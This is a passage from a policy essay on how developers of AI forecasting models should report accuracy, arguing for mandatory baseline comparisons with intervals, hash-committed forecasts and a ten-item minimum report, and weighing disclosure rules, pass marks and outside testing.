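Once a developer has tested a model, adding a simple baseline takes almost no extra work. The developer already has the outcomes, and a constant forecast at last year's base rate takes one line in a spreadsheet. Market prices take more work, because someone has to record them when the model makes its forecasts, but they are usually public.

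A baseline comparison also shows when a model's good score is due to easy questions. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.031 on 400 questions about rare events, 12 of which turn out yes. The developer could truthfully advertise an 88% improvement over always answering 50%, but always answering 3% would score 0.029, slightly better than the model.

Requiring a baseline comparison would also make it harder to present a calibrated base rate as judgement, and it would show whether the expensive part of a system contributes anything. Lin and colleagues mention a study of three forecasting methods built on language models, in which removing the language model did not reduce accuracy.

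Opponents could reply that buyers can test models themselves, on the questions they care about. This is worthwhile for a large bank even if the developer publishes a full report, because the bank's questions will differ from the developer's. But most buyers can't run their own tests, and it would be wasteful for a thousand customers to repeat the same test when the developer could publish the results once.

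OpenAI has proposed a different reform to how benchmarks treat a model's confidence in its own answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*. Benchmarks would penalise wrong answers but not "I don't know", and their instructions would state how confident the model must be to answer. For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer must lose three points if a right answer earns one. At 75% confidence, the expected score from answering is then 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for "I don't know".

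Such a test has a baseline built in, because a model that never answers scores zero. A model that answers every question and is right 60% of the time would average −0.6 points, so its users would be better off if it never answered. But each threshold tests only one kind of decision, so a buyer who needs 95% certainty would learn little from a test at 75%.

### Objections and replies

Developers can pick a weak baseline, or pick questions that make a reasonable baseline look weak. OpenAI built one set of safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and its fixed jailbreak tests use prompts designed to break earlier models. OpenAI discloses both choices and says it expected the older models to do worse on the jailbreak prompts. Still, if two equally safe models fail on different prompts, a test built from the older model's failures will make the newer one look much safer.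 Forecasting questions chosen because an earlier model got them wrong would favor a newer model in the same way.

A rule can limit this by naming the baselines. It could require every report to include a constant forecast at the base rate of earlier questions and, where there is one, the market price when the model made its forecasts. The developer could add others. Publishing the forecasts for each question would be an even better safeguard, because critics could then calculate any baseline the developer left out.

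**Significance thresholds can be gamed.** If developers could call a model "better" whenever the p-value was below 0.05, they would have a reason to run many small tests or one very large one. In a test like the invented one, detecting a true lead of 0.001 takes about 200,000 independent questions. A developer that generated questions automatically from databases might reach that number, and could then call its model "better" because of a lead no buyer would notice. A rule should therefore require developers to report the size of the lead and its interval, so that readers can judge whether the lead is large enough.

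**Questions take too long to resolve.** Paleka and colleagues note that a live test can last months or years. xAI published its cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6 four months apart, so a report on a live test might appear just before a newer model replaces the one tested.

The wait for questions to resolve is a good reason to allow reports in two stages. On release day, the developer would publish its plan and a backtest clearly labelled as one, then add the live results when the questions resolve. Developers already update their cards after release. xAI corrected four sets of results in the Grok 4.6 card within five days, and OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in its first month. Tests of a model's confidence in its own answers don't involve this wait, because the correct answers are already known.

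**Long-range and one-off estimates can't be scored in time.** Suppose one forecaster gives a 2% chance that a model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack within five years, and another gives 0.2%. If no attack happens, their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.000004, and the difference is almost no evidence of who was right. Even with 50 independent events of this kind, each with a true probability of 2%, there would be a 36% chance that none happened.

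This objection is correct, and no reporting format can resolve it. A developer can test the same forecaster on related questions that resolve within a year, but skill over a few months may not carry over to a decade. Developers should publish the reasoning behind a long-range estimate and state that the forecaster has no track record on questions of that kind. Requiring a score would only encourage them to test something easier and present the result as evidence about the long-range estimate.

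**A reporting requirement would be harder on small developers.** Any developer can easily compute the baseline, but a precise test can take thousands of questions. A large company can pay for those more easily than a start-up can, so its results will have narrower confidence intervals.

The rule should require an honest interval but no minimum number of questions, so that a small firm could comply by publishing a wide interval. It is also not clear that small firms would be the ones to struggle. In its 2025 test of Foresight-32B, Lightning Rod Labs voluntarily reported that the market price still beat every language model it had tried, which is the kind of unfavourable comparison that a rule would require.

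### Disclosure, a pass mark or outside testing

A disclosure rule would apply whenever a developer claimed that its model's probabilities were good or better than something else. It is the least burdensome option and resembles the way medicine handles clinical prediction models. Its main weakness is that developers could avoid it by making no such claims. xAI stopped publishing its calibration figure without such a rule, and a rule might lead others to do the same. Developers could also use phrases too vague to test. The rule should therefore cover any published number about a model's probabilities, including a calibration error, as well as any explicit comparison.

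Silence would at least be informative. If most forecasting firms published baseline comparisons, buyers would notice the ones that didn't.

A pass mark would go further and forbid a claim, or the sale of a product, unless the model beat the baseline by a set margin. It would have to use the same margin for very different questions. On baseball games, even the betting odds beat a coin toss by only about 0.01, while on elections that lead might be unimpressive. A pass mark makes more sense for one specific use. A hospital that wants to predict which patients will need intensive care can set a sensible margin because, unlike a general regulator, it knows what it uses now and how much harm a missed case does.

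Outside testing deals best with doubts about developers' honesty, because a developer that enters a live benchmark can't quietly change the questions or the baseline afterwards. Much of the infrastructure already exists. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that ForecastBench opened to outside entries and received them from several teams, including xAI and Lightning Rod.

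However, buyers can't always rely on a general benchmark, because a model that does well on ForecastBench's mix of share prices, armed conflict and weather may do badly on hospital admissions.

Outside testers aren't always independent, either. For all 11 coding and office-work benchmarks in the Grok 4.6 card, xAI took its results from other organisations. One of them was Cursor, which had collaborated on the model and sells access to it. Cursor's result could still be correct, but a rule would need to define "third party".

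A regulator or research institute could also check baseline reports without running any tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* does this with system cards, comparing an Anthropic card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google on transparency and verifiability.

Requiring developers to report a baseline comparison, without setting a pass mark, seems the best starting point. This costs little, lets buyers decide by how much a model must beat the baseline, and produces the data an outside tester would need. Independent testing is worth its extra cost when a mistake could seriously harm people who had no say in choosing the model. Even then, the organisation using the model should set the margin to suit its purpose.

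### A minimum report

Ten items would be enough for a reader to repeat the main calculation and find the most likely weaknesses. In the invented test, they might look like this:

| Item | Running example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and plan | Lower mean Brier score than a constant 0.30; plan public before the first forecast | The date on the public plan |
| 2. Forecaster | One named model version, web search on, published prompt, one run per question | Whether customers get the same version and settings |
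| 3. Questions | All 400 eligible politics and economics questions that opened on one site in March; 120 turned out yes; none dropped or unanswered | The site's own list of questions |
| 4. Timing | Live test; forecasts at noon on the day after each question opened | Time stamps on the forecasts |
| 5. Baselines | Constant 0.30 from the previous year's questions; also last year's base rate for each type of question | The previous year's outcomes |
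| 6. Scores | Model 0.190; constant 0.210; base rate by type 0.195 | The average of the published per-question scores |
| 7. Lead and interval | 0.020 over the constant, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.047 | The same calculation in any statistics program |
| 8. Linked questions | 50 clusters of eight, grouped by election, bill or economic release; effective sample size 145 | Whether questions about one event share a cluster |
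| 9. Smallest useful lead and verdict | 0.01; advantage over the constant not shown; not materially worse | Whether the verdict follows from item 7 |
| 10. Other attempts and data | No other models, prompts or question sets tried; forecasts, outcomes and clusters in a public file | The file, but not the claim about other attempts |

The developer could have written a much more attractive announcement from the same results: "9.5% more accurate than the baseline on 400 real-world questions." That would be true, but readers of the report also learn that the lead could easily be luck, and that three quarters of it disappears against a slightly better baseline. In a complete report, the developer would also give an interval for the remaining lead of 0.005 and include market prices if the site had them.

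The same ten items work for a model's confidence in its own answers, with the model's accuracy on earlier questions as the baseline.

A developer may not want to reveal its forecasts while the questions are still open, because rivals could copy them. It can instead publish a hash, a short code calculated from the forecast file. Editing the file would change the hash. When the questions resolve, the developer releases the forecasts and anyone can check that they match the hash. The hash has to be public from the start. Lin and colleagues fixed their plan and hashed it before opening the final test data, but they kept the hash on their own computers, so, as they acknowledge, no outsider can confirm the date.

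Item 10 is the hardest to verify. As with registered plans, a developer could publish several hashes and reveal only the best set of forecasts, unless a single registry recorded every hash under the developer's name. Even then, private experiments would stay hidden. Lin and colleagues disclosed that they had amended their plan 44 times, often in response to earlier results, and had added one of their three hypotheses after seeing a promising sign in the development data. Few companies would volunteer that kind of information. A rule could require a senior employee to sign the statement about other attempts, which would at least make a false statement riskier.
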